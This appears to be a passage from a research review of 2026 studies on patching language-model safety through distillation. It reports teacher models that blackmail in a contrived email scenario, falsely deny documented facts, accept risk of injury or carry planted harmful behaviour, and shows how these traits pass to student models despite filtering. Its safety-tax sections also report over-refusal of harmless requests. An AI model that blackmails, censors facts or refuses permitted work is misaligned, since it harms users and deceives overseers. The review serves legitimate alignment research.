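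Even a trivial method achieves a one-for-one trade-off on this scale. If a developer sends half of all requests to the original model and half to a model that produces nonsense, half of the bad behaviour and half of the ability remain. Training on Llama answers and then briefly on the model's own earlier answers gave a better trade-off than training on Llama answers alone. It often restored the mathematical ability without bringing back much of the planted behaviour. In some cases, both measures were best after training on only 320 of the model's own answers. However, the researchers chose the best points in each run by checking how often the planted behaviour appeared, which a developer who didn't know the trigger could not do.

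### Distilling a safety prompt into the weights

Using a prompted copy of the student as the teacher avoids the problem of unfamiliar style. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025), an early attempt, did not take full advantage of this because it trained a model on reasoning that a different model wrote under a safety prompt, for both ordinary requests and jailbreaks. In later methods, the student writes the text and a prompted copy of the student acts as the teacher. *PolicyAlign*, for example, prompts the teacher with a written policy.

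Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the side effects in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The "safety tax" is the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. They first compared a model with and without a safety prompt on 500 harmful requests. The two versions differed most in the first ten tokens of the response and much less after about the thirtieth. Words such as "Sure" and "Here" accounted for much of the difference. Supervised fine-tuning gives every token of a response equal weight, so most of the training is on text that has little to do with the decision to refuse.

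In their method, the student $S$ answers a request $x$ without any special prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, $T$, reads the same answer with an added instruction $c$, and training lowers

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \sim S(\cdot \mid x).$$

In practice, the loss was an equal mix of forward and reverse KL. The teacher's instruction, $c$, is to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. Where the instruction makes no difference, the teacher and student start out in agreement, so there is nothing to correct.

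The choice of instruction matters a great deal. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned the original model's unsafe answer into a safe one. Among the instructions they used for training, this rate ranged from 9% to 78%. In all three models they tested, the higher the rate was, the fewer harmful answers the student gave. A developer can measure this rate before training.

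They compared their method with two alternatives on five models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. One alternative was supervised fine-tuning on a larger DeepSeek model's answers. The other was ThinkSafe, the method of Lee, Park and colleagues that trains a model on its own filtered answers. These are the averages over the five models:

| | Original model | Outside teacher | Own filtered answers | On-policy |
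|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 54.1% | 41.3% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| Refusals of harmless requests (WildBenign) | 0.3% | 1.8% | 17.7% | 11.3% |
| Average score for mathematics, science and code | 68.3 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 67.9 |

On-policy training almost eliminated the loss of reasoning ability while making the models much safer. But the trained models also refused about one harmless request in nine, compared with one in 300 for the original models. In one Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 20.8%. A developer who checked only that model's reasoning would have missed this side effect, because its average reasoning score rose slightly, from 71.4 to 72.0.

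The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy text. The on-policy students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, while the ThinkSafe students learned only from sampled text. All the methods used the same learning rate, and Joshi's results suggest that supervised fine-tuning might have done better with a learning rate chosen for it. Ye and colleagues found a similar advantage with their prompt for classifying hateful content, but that is weak evidence about refusals.

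Other researchers try to reduce drift by training on fewer tokens. *EOPSA* (2026) identifies two faults in distilling a safety prompt over a whole response. Once the student has started an unsafe answer, the teacher's guidance breaks down later in the text. The safety prompt also changes the teacher's style, so much of the loss comes from wording unrelated to safety. *SafeSteer* (2026) applies reverse KL only to safety-related tokens. Applying the loss to the whole vocabulary instead lowered scores in mathematics and programming. *SafeSteer* also found that attacks succeeded more often against students of a prompted teacher than against students of a teacher with steered activations, because a prompted model does not refuse consistently.

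### A different teacher for each kind of prompt

A developer can also use more than one teacher. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on data that gave them a useful skill, such as writing SQL database queries, but also made them answer harmful requests. They wanted to remove the harmful behaviour and keep the skill. The student started as a copy of the compromised model. The original model, which still refused harmful requests, was its teacher on harmful prompts, and the compromised model was its teacher on prompts about the skill.

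For each token, the researchers took the set $K$ of the teacher's most likely next tokens (50 of them in one set of experiments) and lumped all the others together. The loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{v \in K} T(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{S(v)} + \bar{T}\log\frac{\bar{T}}{\bar{S}},$$

where $\bar{T}$ and $\bar{S}$ are the total probabilities that teacher and student give to tokens outside $K$. This keeps the student from lowering its loss by matching thousands of tiny probabilities, the problem that Zhan and colleagues had noticed. On prompts about the skill, the loss starts near zero because the student is a copy of its teacher there. Despite the method's name, the training procedure uses stored examples and not text that the student writes.

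Before repair with the two-teacher method, a Llama-2 model wrote about 61% of SQL queries correctly and answered 62% of harmful requests. Afterwards it wrote 62.6% of queries correctly and answered 2.4% of harmful requests. Guo and colleagues tried four other repair methods on the same model. One kept almost as much of the SQL skill, but the model still answered 6.3% of harmful requests, and another reduced the share of correct queries to 35.8%. When the attacker had used a different prompt format from the one used in the repair, the model answered 2.3% of harmful requests after the two-teacher repair, compared with 47.6% and 84.0% after two of the other methods.

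The researchers also trained a student without the SQL teacher. It answered about as many harmful requests as the student with two teachers, but its SQL score fell from 60.7% to 56.3%. When they replaced the compromised teacher with a model that had learned only SQL, the student's score rose to 69.2%.

The repaired Llama model gave harmful answers to 2.4% of requests in its usual prompt format and 19.7% in a bare one. Before the attack, the original model, which served as the safety teacher, had answered 1.7% and 18.6% of the same requests in those formats. The student had therefore copied its teacher closely, including the teacher's weakness to the bare format. Guo and colleagues instead treat the repaired model's higher rate in that format as a limit on how durable any such repair can be.

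A developer making a safety patch could use the same arrangement, with the edited model as teacher for dangerous requests and the original model as teacher for everything else. The student would then not have to imitate the edit's side effects on ordinary prompts. Guo's experiments, which covered database queries, dialogue summaries and shell commands, offer limited support for this. They measured each model's harmful answers and the skill it had learned, but not its other abilities. The arrangement also requires someone to label every training prompt, and a borderline request may fit neither label.

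### A narrow patch with limits on side effects

Few researchers set a limit on acceptable side effects and then test whether they stay within it. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, which addresses a fault in small models that act on private data. Such a model might correctly delete a file after a lawyer has lifted the legal hold on it, then delete a similar file that is still on hold. In the worst case, an earlier correct deletion like this cut the share of safe sessions from 94.5% to 47.1%.

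The teacher was a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that rarely made this mistake. It worked through queues of requests that always paired a forbidden item with a similar allowed one. The researchers then trained LoRA adapters for eleven student models from eight developers on 2,808 examples of the teacher's decisions. The loss covered only four decisions in each conversation. On new queues of the same types, every student was safe in at least 99.9% of sessions.

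Before looking at side effects, the researchers set margins of five points on IFEval, four on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and five on XSTest, which measures refusals of harmless requests. A student passed only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its loss was below the margin. All eleven passed on MMLU-Pro and XSTest. On IFEval, GLM-4.7-Flash did not pass, losing about four points with an interval from 0.6 to 7.6, and neither did one of two runs with a small Qwen model. MiniCPM5-2B's refusals of harmless requests fell by 11.6 points. That counts as a pass and may be welcome, but it is a large change in behaviour that the patch was not supposed to affect.

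Most of these students learned from a model by a different developer, and the damage was still small. This may be partly because the examples were short tool calls, so the students had no style of reasoning to pick up. But the researchers did not test long mathematical problems, where off-model data had done the most harm.

Narrow training can also produce a fix that carries over poorly to other tasks. In Nemotron-Cascade-2, the patch removed only about 9% of the effect on two types of task not included in training, and the interval included zero. The choice of training data also mattered. When the researchers left out the allowed items that resembled forbidden ones, one student was safe in 42.1% of sessions, down from 81.8% before any training.

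### Careful copying of a misaligned teacher

On-policy distillation might seem to protect a student from its teacher's hidden traits, since the student never trains on a word the teacher wrote. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, show that it does not. They made teachers misaligned by training them on harmful answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. The students started from the aligned model from which each teacher had come. They trained on harmless prompts in one of three ways: on the teacher's text, on the teacher's full probabilities over that text, or on-policy. In the on-policy version, the student wrote the answer $y$ and training lowered

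$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\sum_t \big[\log S(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log T(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big],$$

so the teacher supplied only one number for each token.

The table gives the share of coherent but misaligned answers from Llama students, averaged over four teachers. The teachers gave such answers 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%.

| Training method | Students trained on varied prompts | Students trained on mathematical problems |
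|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With varied prompts, on-policy training passed on more misalignment than training on the teacher's text. In a test with Qwen, the researchers filtered misaligned answers out of the student's own writing before each update, keeping 80–85% of the text, but the student still became just as misaligned as without the filter. On-policy training therefore does more than reinforce bad answers that the student already gives occasionally. All of these students trained with LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' caution about subliminal learning may apply here too.

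Students trained on mathematical problems picked up much less of the teacher's misalignment, even though they saw more than six times as many examples in each pass through the data. But a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on correct solutions that neither model had written still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher's influence from that of the text. They had one misaligned Qwen model write the answers and another, the teacher, supply the probabilities. Students of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time, whichever model had written the text. With a teacher misaligned on summaries of sports articles, the figure was 13% or 16%, depending on the writer. The pattern of misalignment across subjects also followed the teacher rather than the writer.

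A serious problem for the view that careful training keeps drift small is that a more faithful student also copies more of its teacher's faults. On-policy text and full probabilities reduce the drift that comes from copying by making the student more faithful. If an edit has made the teacher curt or overcautious, better distillation will preserve that too.

Faithful copying also helps when the teacher is aligned. When Askin's team trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, all three methods reduced misalignment to nearly the original model's level, whereas misaligned teachers had passed on only part of their misalignment. The researchers suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. If so, a patch that restores behaviour the model once had should be easier to copy than one that teaches it something new.

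## Whether filtering or a different starting model keeps unwanted traits out

Faithful copying passes on a teacher's faults as well as its strengths, so a developer has to take separate steps to keep a known fault out of the student. The developer can delete the training examples that show the fault, or start the student from a different model, since subliminal learning works best between models that share starting weights. Experiments from 2026 suggest that deleting examples often does surprisingly little and that a different starting model protects the student only in some cases. Keeping the prompts and having a cleaner model answer them worked better.

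### The same prompts with different teachers

Filtering is appealing because much of a model's behaviour seems to come from supervised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes a test of this on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The company's interpretability team started with versions that were only pretrained and gave them Google's supervised fine-tuning but none of the later stages. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones on tests of refusals, unsafe answers and cheating at programming tasks. The team does not claim that this holds for other companies' models.

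If the fine-tuning data cause a bad trait, removing the answers that show the trait should remove it from the model. In June 2026 Google DeepMind reported that this often fails, and tried to find out why by studying three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- Negative emotion. The team repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and another model graded the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion. The model summarised documents from 2026, and the team counted how often it doubted that the year really was 2026.
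- Blackmail. In a contrived scenario that Anthropic devised, a model handling a company's email finds evidence of an affair and can use it as leverage.

The team considered seven reasons why a filter might fail:

- It misses very mild examples, and the student generalises from them to stronger ones.
- The teacher passes the trait on subliminally, through unrelated data.
- The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what its pretraining text said about Gemini.
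- The remaining answers still suggest a kind of assistant that has the trait, and the student becomes that kind of assistant.
- The training prompts don't cover the situations where the trait appears, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining.
- Some prompts push the student towards the trait whoever answers them.
- Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that no later data would change it.

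To separate these, the team took 10,000 random prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show the traits, and prepared four sets of answers. One set was the original answers from that data, which the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each wrote one of the other three sets. The team then trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Since the prompts and the starting weights stayed the same, any difference between the students had to come from the answers.

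The student of Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion and blackmail, while the student trained on Olmo's data did not. The scores of Kimi's and GLM's students also moved toward those of their teachers. Pretraining had therefore not determined these two traits, and the prompts alone did not cause them. However, the students did not match their teachers closely. They doubted the date less often and blackmailed more often.

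Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and it hardly depended on the source of the answers. The cause may be Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts, the answers to those prompts, or both. The team did not investigate further.

### Deleting prompts and replacing answers

The team next looked for the examples responsible. For date confusion, they picked out the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 where either answer involved role-play. They then trained students on different combinations, with the same pattern for both traits:

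| Relevant prompts | All other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | No |

Changing the answers to 5–7% of the prompts could therefore add or remove the trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

A toy model shows how both can be true. Suppose the student's tendency to doubt the date is $u + v$, where $u$ comes from the general manner it learns from all its training answers and $v$ applies only to prompts about dates. Gemini's answers to the other 9,266 prompts raise $u$. If the developer deletes the date prompts, $v$ stays at zero and the tendency is still $u$. If the developer instead replaces Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's, training pushes $v$ below zero until $u + v$ is close to zero.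 The toy model does not explain why answers on other subjects raise $u$.

The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student model that learns this readiness also learns to blackmail. Many subsets of Gemini's answers increased blackmail when the team added them to Olmo's data, including the answers to just 89 safety-dataset prompts that either model had refused. Little besides the date prompts affected date confusion.

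Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, repeated the comparison with public models from different families. Each teacher answered 20,000 prompts drawn from the same Olmo collection, and a student was then trained on the answers with LoRA. For one trait, the answers cost about $3 and the training about $30, so researchers outside the large companies can afford to check this kind of result.

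In Conmy's blackmail experiment, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4, which blackmailed in almost every run. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been through chat training and blackmailed in 4.7% of runs before distillation. After distillation the rate was 25.8%, averaged over three training runs that ranged from 21% to 31%. The training data included 844 role-play prompts, 4.2% of the total. Deleting them left the rate at 26.2%. Replacing Gemma's answers to them with answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails, cut the rate to 8.7%, removing about four-fifths of the increase.

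The contrast was even clearer for censorship. Conmy's teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, falsely denied about 44% of documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. The student, a small Llama base model, denied about 1% before training. A classifier found only four China-sensitive answers among the 20,000 training answers. After Conmy removed everything the classifier flagged, the trained student still denied about 35% of the facts. He then added 660 new prompts about China. The student's denial rate rose to 48% when it was trained on Qwen's answers to these prompts, and fell to about 5% when it was trained on honest answers from Gemma 3.

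The same difference appeared in agents that act over many steps. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models trained on an adversarial model's records still showed raised misalignment when the harmful actions had first been removed. Generating harmless records from the start did reduce the misalignment.

These results count against any plan that relies on discarding examples. Greenblatt, for instance, proposes having a possibly misaligned model produce examples and discarding those that contain cheating. It would probably be safer to have a more trustworthy model redo the discarded tasks, if one can do them. The two-teacher method of Guo and colleagues already follows this principle by having the original model answer harmful prompts.

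Replacement is also difficult because the developer must know about the trait and find the prompts that matter. The link between role-play and blackmail, for example, was not obvious beforehand. Conmy compares such fixes to whack-a-mole because each one treats a symptom and leaves the cause alone.

A replacement teacher can also make the student less capable. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on a test of learning from context. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student. When a user mentioned losing a screw, that student reasoned for only 155 tokens, answered the practical question and missed an instruction about its persona.

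### Where filters work

The filters may not have been good enough at finding the right examples. Rosser and Lee tested this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight Olmo model on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that emerged, such as using bold type, giving both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing. They then scored every example for its likely contribution to each behaviour, using methods that ranged from having a language model read the example to estimating its influence from gradients.

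Removing the highest-scoring 10% of examples and retraining generally did no better than removing 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples used "valid" together with words such as "feelings", yet removing fifty times as many left the habit intact. The researchers could reliably filter out only refusal.

The same methods worked well on a narrower problem. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A language model that read the examples found 97.3% of the bad ones, and removing them reduced the rate to zero. Removing the same number of examples at random reduced it only to 13.9%. So a filter can work when the trait comes from one recognisable source and the rest of the data do not encourage it.

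Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning brought out most of the seven behaviours rather than teaching them. Olmo's earlier training had included chat-like data, so the model may already have learned to act as an assistant with these habits. Training on programming problems alone made it lean liberal and give both sides of an argument. It did not make the model refuse more, which fits with refusal being easy to filter out. This is only partly reassuring for someone making a safety patch, because a filter that happens to discard refusals could make the model refuse less.

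This explanation doesn't apply to date confusion or blackmail, because those two traits depended on the teacher. A habit that most chatbots share will emerge no matter which model wrote the answers.

A stricter filter did not help with a trait that came from a particular teacher either. Conmy trained a Qwen base model on answers from Gemma 3, which shows distress when people keep telling it that it is wrong. He first removed every answer that a grading model flagged for any negative emotion. The student's average distress score was 0.68 out of 10, well above that of a student trained on a calmer Llama model's answers. Combining several graders' judgements nearly doubled the number of discarded answers, from 1,011 to 1,988, but lowered the score only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between runs. The student's distress was still much milder than Gemma's, so only part of the trait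 transferred.

Related examples left in the data could explain some of these failures. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers filtered out examples of a model answering questionable requests with fan fiction, but further training still strengthened the habit. They suggest that other fan fiction examples encouraged it.

A related problem with banning particular tokens is that the model may overuse others instead. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, used system prompts to give small Qwen and Llama models a favourite animal or an emotion, then had them continue lists of numbers or symbols. They banned whichever character a model overused and generated the lists again. In 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, the model then overused a different character, which never happened with neutral prompts. When they banned all digits, a model prompted to love snails wrote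 "Snail", and when they banned that too, it wrote "snai".

The differences that survive a ban may still be harder for a student to learn. The widest ban Kim and Choi tried left two teachers' outputs 81% as different as before but cut the transfer to students to a quarter of its previous level. They also halved the transfer by overriding the small circuit that writes the trait into the teacher's output. Overriding the same number of random parts of the network had no detectable effect. Overriding the circuit requires access to the teacher's internals, which the developer of a patch usually has.

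### Students from another model family

Starting from a different model sometimes kept a trait out. When Conmy tried to pass Gemma 4's tendency to blackmail to a nine-billion-weight Qwen base model, the student blackmailed in 0–1% of runs. A three-billion-weight Llama model blackmailed in at most 3%, but he attributes this to the model being too small to follow the scenario. That explanation is less convincing for the Qwen student, which did engage with the scenario.

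The distinction matters because a student that can't carry out blackmail may seem not to have picked up the trait. In Google DeepMind's test, Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed it only slightly less often than the other students, but took it least often. The training therefore seems to have changed what the student chose to do, as well as how often it noticed the opportunity.

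In the CTGT study, training American student models on financial answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek did not make them more censored, whereas Conmy's Llama student picked up Qwen's denials. The results may differ because CTGT's financial prompts covered a much narrower range of subjects, but the two studies also used different teachers and students.

The most controlled evidence on changing the starting model comes from Tang and Yen's *Imprinting*. They used 22 short scenarios to train two teachers with opposite preferences from the same Qwen3-32B model. For example, when a change carried a 2% chance of injury, one teacher learned to wait until the risk was gone and the other learned to proceed. During training, they pushed each model's internal activations towards the opposite choice, so that its preference had to hold despite the push.

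Tang and Yen measured harm avoidance with ManagerBench, a test in which a model running an operation must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of cases, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3% and the unmodified model in 50.6%. Because training a model on the answer format alone had reproduced more than half of the shift in a pilot, they changed the format and added a control teacher trained on neutral statements. The control teacher's harm avoidance did not differ significantly from the unmodified model's.

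The teachers then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept 6,943 questions for which every teacher produced a correct answer, and trained students from three model families on those answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The table shows the students' harm avoidance. The last two columns show the gap, in percentage points, between students of the two opposed teachers, first for the Qwen teachers and then for a similar pair made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

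| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap (Qwen teachers) | Gap (Mistral teachers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 | 13.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 | 0.3 |

The gaps of 27.7 and 23.5 points were the largest from three training runs of each student model. The average gaps were about 23 points for Qwen and 20 for Granite, which are still far too large to be due to chance.

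Two of the three students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm more often than before distillation. Distilling from any of the Qwen teachers tended to raise harm avoidance, but the harm-accepting teacher raised it less or lowered it slightly. A developer who compared the Ministral student only with its starting model would have seen an improvement and missed the teacher's influence. Two standard tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests would not have revealed the teacher's influence either, since neither ranked the students consistently by teacher.

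The harm-avoiding students were also more likely than the original models to abandon their goal when only property was at risk, so part of the change was general caution.

The Mistral results show how much the outcome can depend on the pairing of teacher and student. The two Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points on harm avoidance, close to the 31.4 points between the Qwen teachers, yet their Granite students were almost identical. The gap between their Ministral students was only six points, even though Ministral comes from the same company as the teachers. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. A developer can't assume that a student from another family is safe, or that one from the same family is at the greatest risk.

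### Removing the trait from the text or the student

Tang and Yen next asked which parts of the answers carried the trait. They compared the two Qwen teachers and found divergence tokens at about 2% of positions. These were mostly ordinary words and formatting, including "spread" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one.

Leaving these positions out of the training loss reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for the Qwen student and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce it consistently, and neither change significantly affected accuracy. A small fraction of the text therefore carried much, but not all, of the trait. A developer also needs two versions of the teacher, one with the trait and one without, to find these positions. The original and edited models might work as this pair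 if the edit caused the trait, but not if both have it.

Paraphrasing worked less well. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models reword the answers, then trained all three on each version. In every combination, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than its counterpart. About two-thirds of the original divergence tokens were still divergence tokens after Qwen reworded the answers.

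The model that reworded the answers could also influence the student. When Ministral, the least harm-avoiding of the three models, reworded the unmodified teacher's answers, the Qwen student's harm avoidance fell 14.5 points below its starting level. Having a different model paraphrase the answers therefore can't replace having a clean model answer the questions.

Half of the Qwen student's training answers had to come from the unmodified teacher before its harm avoidance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a student trained only on that teacher's answers. The Granite student needed three-quarters. In the blackmail and date experiments, changing 4–7% of the answers removed most or all of the trait. The harm-avoidance experiments probably required a larger share because no particular group of science questions dealt with harm, so there was no small set of prompts to target.

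On-policy distillation did not keep the trait out either, and Askin and colleagues found the same for misaligned teachers. The Qwen student avoided harm in 28.4% of cases with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For the Granite student, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are smaller than before, but the researchers used different training settings and did not tune them, so the comparison does not show that on-policy distillation is safer.

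Tang and Yen also tried safety training after distillation. The best general method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. It raised harm avoidance in students of both the harm-accepting and the unmodified teacher:

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher: before and after DPO | Unmodified teacher: before and after DPO | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
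| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% → 39.3% | 45.6% → 52.1% | 12.8 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% → 65.5% | 44.7% → 72.5% | 7.0 points |

For Granite, DPO more than made up for the effect of the harm-accepting teacher in absolute terms, but it did not remove the difference between the teachers. For Qwen, that difference hardly shrank. After DPO, the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen student complied with 4% of the harmful requests on one test, compared with 7% for the unmodified teacher's student. A developer who used only that test might have preferred the harm-accepting teacher's student, even though it was more willing to put people at risk.

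Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers made the students much less safe. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four, and they complied with about 60% of harmful requests. The learning rate was twenty times higher than for DPO, so the settings may have caused this rather than the method.

### Which explanations survive

Subliminal learning through shared weights can't be the main explanation for these results, because traits passed between Gemini models with different starting weights, and from Gemma to Nemotron, Qwen to Llama and Qwen to Granite. Two Gemini models may behave alike enough to count as matched, but this is much less plausible for Qwen and Granite. Shared weights are still an additional risk for a typical safety patch.

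Pretraining also did not make date confusion or blackmail permanent, since training on other teachers' answers removed both. It is still plausible that pretraining made permanent the general chatbot habits that Rosser and Lee could not filter out.

Two results also count against the explanation that a student comes to regard itself as its teacher. When Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names, the student no longer identified itself as Gemma but showed just as much distress. Google DeepMind reports that the three traits it studied responded differently to the same changes, which is hard to explain if they all come from a single underlying "Gemini-ness".

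Gaps in the training prompts help explain why deletion fails, because a student with no examples for a situation has to generalise from others. But these gaps can't explain why students trained on identical prompts turned out differently when the answers came from different teachers.

Two explanations remain. The filter may have missed mild examples of the trait, or the student may pick up a whole kind of assistant. Missed examples explain negative emotion well. Of the extra answers that Conmy's stricter filter caught, 93% never scored above 2 out of 10, so many others may have fallen just below the threshold. For censorship, early follow-up work suggests that answers on politics in general may have carried the trait. Missed examples are a less convincing explanation when the training data is correct solutions to science problems, because choosing "rather" or "spread" in a solution would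 have to show a slight acceptance of harm, and it isn't clear what evidence could refute that.

The other explanation fits more of the results but is even harder to test. If answers about science suggest a hard-nosed assistant, a student might become more hard-nosed about injuries too. But then one might also expect it to answer more harmful requests, and Tang and Yen found no consistent change of that kind, so the student would have to become hard-nosed in some ways and not others. Nor does this explain why the Mistral teachers had so little effect on Granite. Both explanations may be partly right, and either way, a filter that looks for the trait's subject matter will miss much of what carries the trait.

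### An experiment that could settle the question

The existing studies changed the starting model or the data, but rarely both in the same experiment. A better test would start with two teachers that differ in only one trait, as Tang and Yen's did, and have both answer the same broad set of prompts. Students would start from the teachers' original weights, from another model in the same family and from an unrelated model. Each would have to be capable of showing the trait, so that a null result meant something. For each starting model, the researchers would compare five training sets:

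1. All answers from the teacher with the trait.
2. The same answers without the prompts most relevant to the trait.
3. The same answers without an equal number of random prompts.
4. The same answers, with the clean teacher answering the relevant prompts.
5. The same answers, with the clean teacher answering an equal number of random prompts.

If shared weights cause most of the transfer, it should be much stronger in students that start from the same weights as their teachers, even when the training data leaves out the relevant prompts. If mild examples of the trait are responsible, progressively stricter filters should weaken it in every student. If students learn a general assistant character, clean answers to random prompts should also weaken the trait somewhat, and related traits should rise and fall with it. If the training data covers too few of the relevant prompts, adding clean answers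 to those prompts should remove the trait, while clean answers to other prompts should have little effect.

The test would need several training runs for each combination, because with only one, a filter could easily appear to reduce or increase an unwanted trait by chance. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, removing one plan from the training data changed a student's rate of destructive choices from 8.8% to 27.8%. The researchers interpret this change as a sign of how much runs vary, not as an effect of removing that plan.

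For its results to apply directly to safety patches, the experiment would also need a third teacher that has the trait but has learned to hide it. None of the three main studies included such a teacher.

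## Whether tests can show that nothing else changed

A developer who has filtered the training answers or changed the starting model still has to test the finished copy. Checking whether a known trait is gone is fairly easy, but checking that nothing else changed is much harder because there are always prompts that nobody tried. Tests can show that drift is below some limit for a stated kind of prompt, but they can't rule out drift on other prompts. Comparing benchmark scores, the most common test, can miss changes in a large share of a model's answers.

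### Choosing a model to compare with

The obvious way to test whether a patch left other behaviour alone is to compare the student with the original model. This works less well for behaviour close to the target change, where the patch should cause some differences. Comparing the student with the edited teacher catches only copying errors, so a student that faithfully copied an overcautious teacher would pass.

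For unlearning, the usual ideal is a model retrained without the unwanted data, like the oracles of Lee and colleagues. It shows which losses were unavoidable. But retraining a commercial model costs about as much as building it. A patch that adds refusals also has no such model to be compared with, because deleting text from the training data would not have produced the refusals.

Every comparison must allow for chance. If a chatbot refuses a request 90% of the time, two of its answers to that request will disagree in $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of cases. A copy that agrees with it 82% of the time on that request could therefore be perfect. Training adds more variation. Two Nano-GPT models trained on the same text in a different order disagreed on a quarter of their predictions.

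### Harm close to the removed data

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) compared unlearned models, example by example, with models retrained without the removed data. They trained a ResNet-56 network on the CIFAR-100 photographs and then tried to remove the influence of half of the couch pictures. A network retrained without those pictures still recognised 47.4% of them, because it had learned from the other couch pictures. An unlearning method that reduced this figure to zero would have removed too much.

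Gradient ascent, one of the methods tested, trains the network to do worse on the deleted pictures. It left accuracy at 98.6% over all the retained pictures, 1.3 points below retraining, but at 66.6% on the retained couches, 33.1 points below. Couches make up about one in 200 of the retained pictures, so failing on a third of them lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Another method, Influence Unlearning, ranked second of seven for average closeness to retraining but was still 25 points below it on the retained couches.

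Their analysis of a simple linear model explains the pattern. Let $x_f$ be the features of the deleted example and $x_q$ those of another example. To a first approximation, gradient ascent adds an error on $x_q$ of

$$c\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2,$$

where $c$ does not depend on $x_q$. For features of equal length, an example with a similarity of 0.8 to the deleted one suffers 16 times as much added error as an example with a similarity of 0.2.

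Many methods repair the damage by training further on retained examples. In a similar simple model, Dolgova and Stich show that this can restore agreement with a retrained model on those examples while leaving errors on new examples that resemble the deleted ones. A developer who tests only on the retained examples used for training could miss these errors.

Their remedy is a form of distillation. They train a small teacher on the retained pictures that look most like the deleted ones and use its predictions as labels for the deleted pictures. This brought accuracy on the retained couches to 97.4%, though accuracy on new couches was still 6.6 points below that of a retrained model.

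To find the vulnerable examples without retraining, the researchers take one step of gradient ascent on a spare copy of the network and see where accuracy falls most. A chatbot developer could use the same method to choose test prompts. If a patch is meant to stop the chatbot from giving advice on culturing viruses, the method might pick out questions about vaccines or food safety. However, the evidence comes only from image classifiers, and a chatbot's subjects are less clearly separated than image categories.

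### Accuracy can stay the same while answers change

Three measures compare two models more closely than their scores do: the agreement rate and the KL divergence on unrelated prompts, and the number of flips, which are answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

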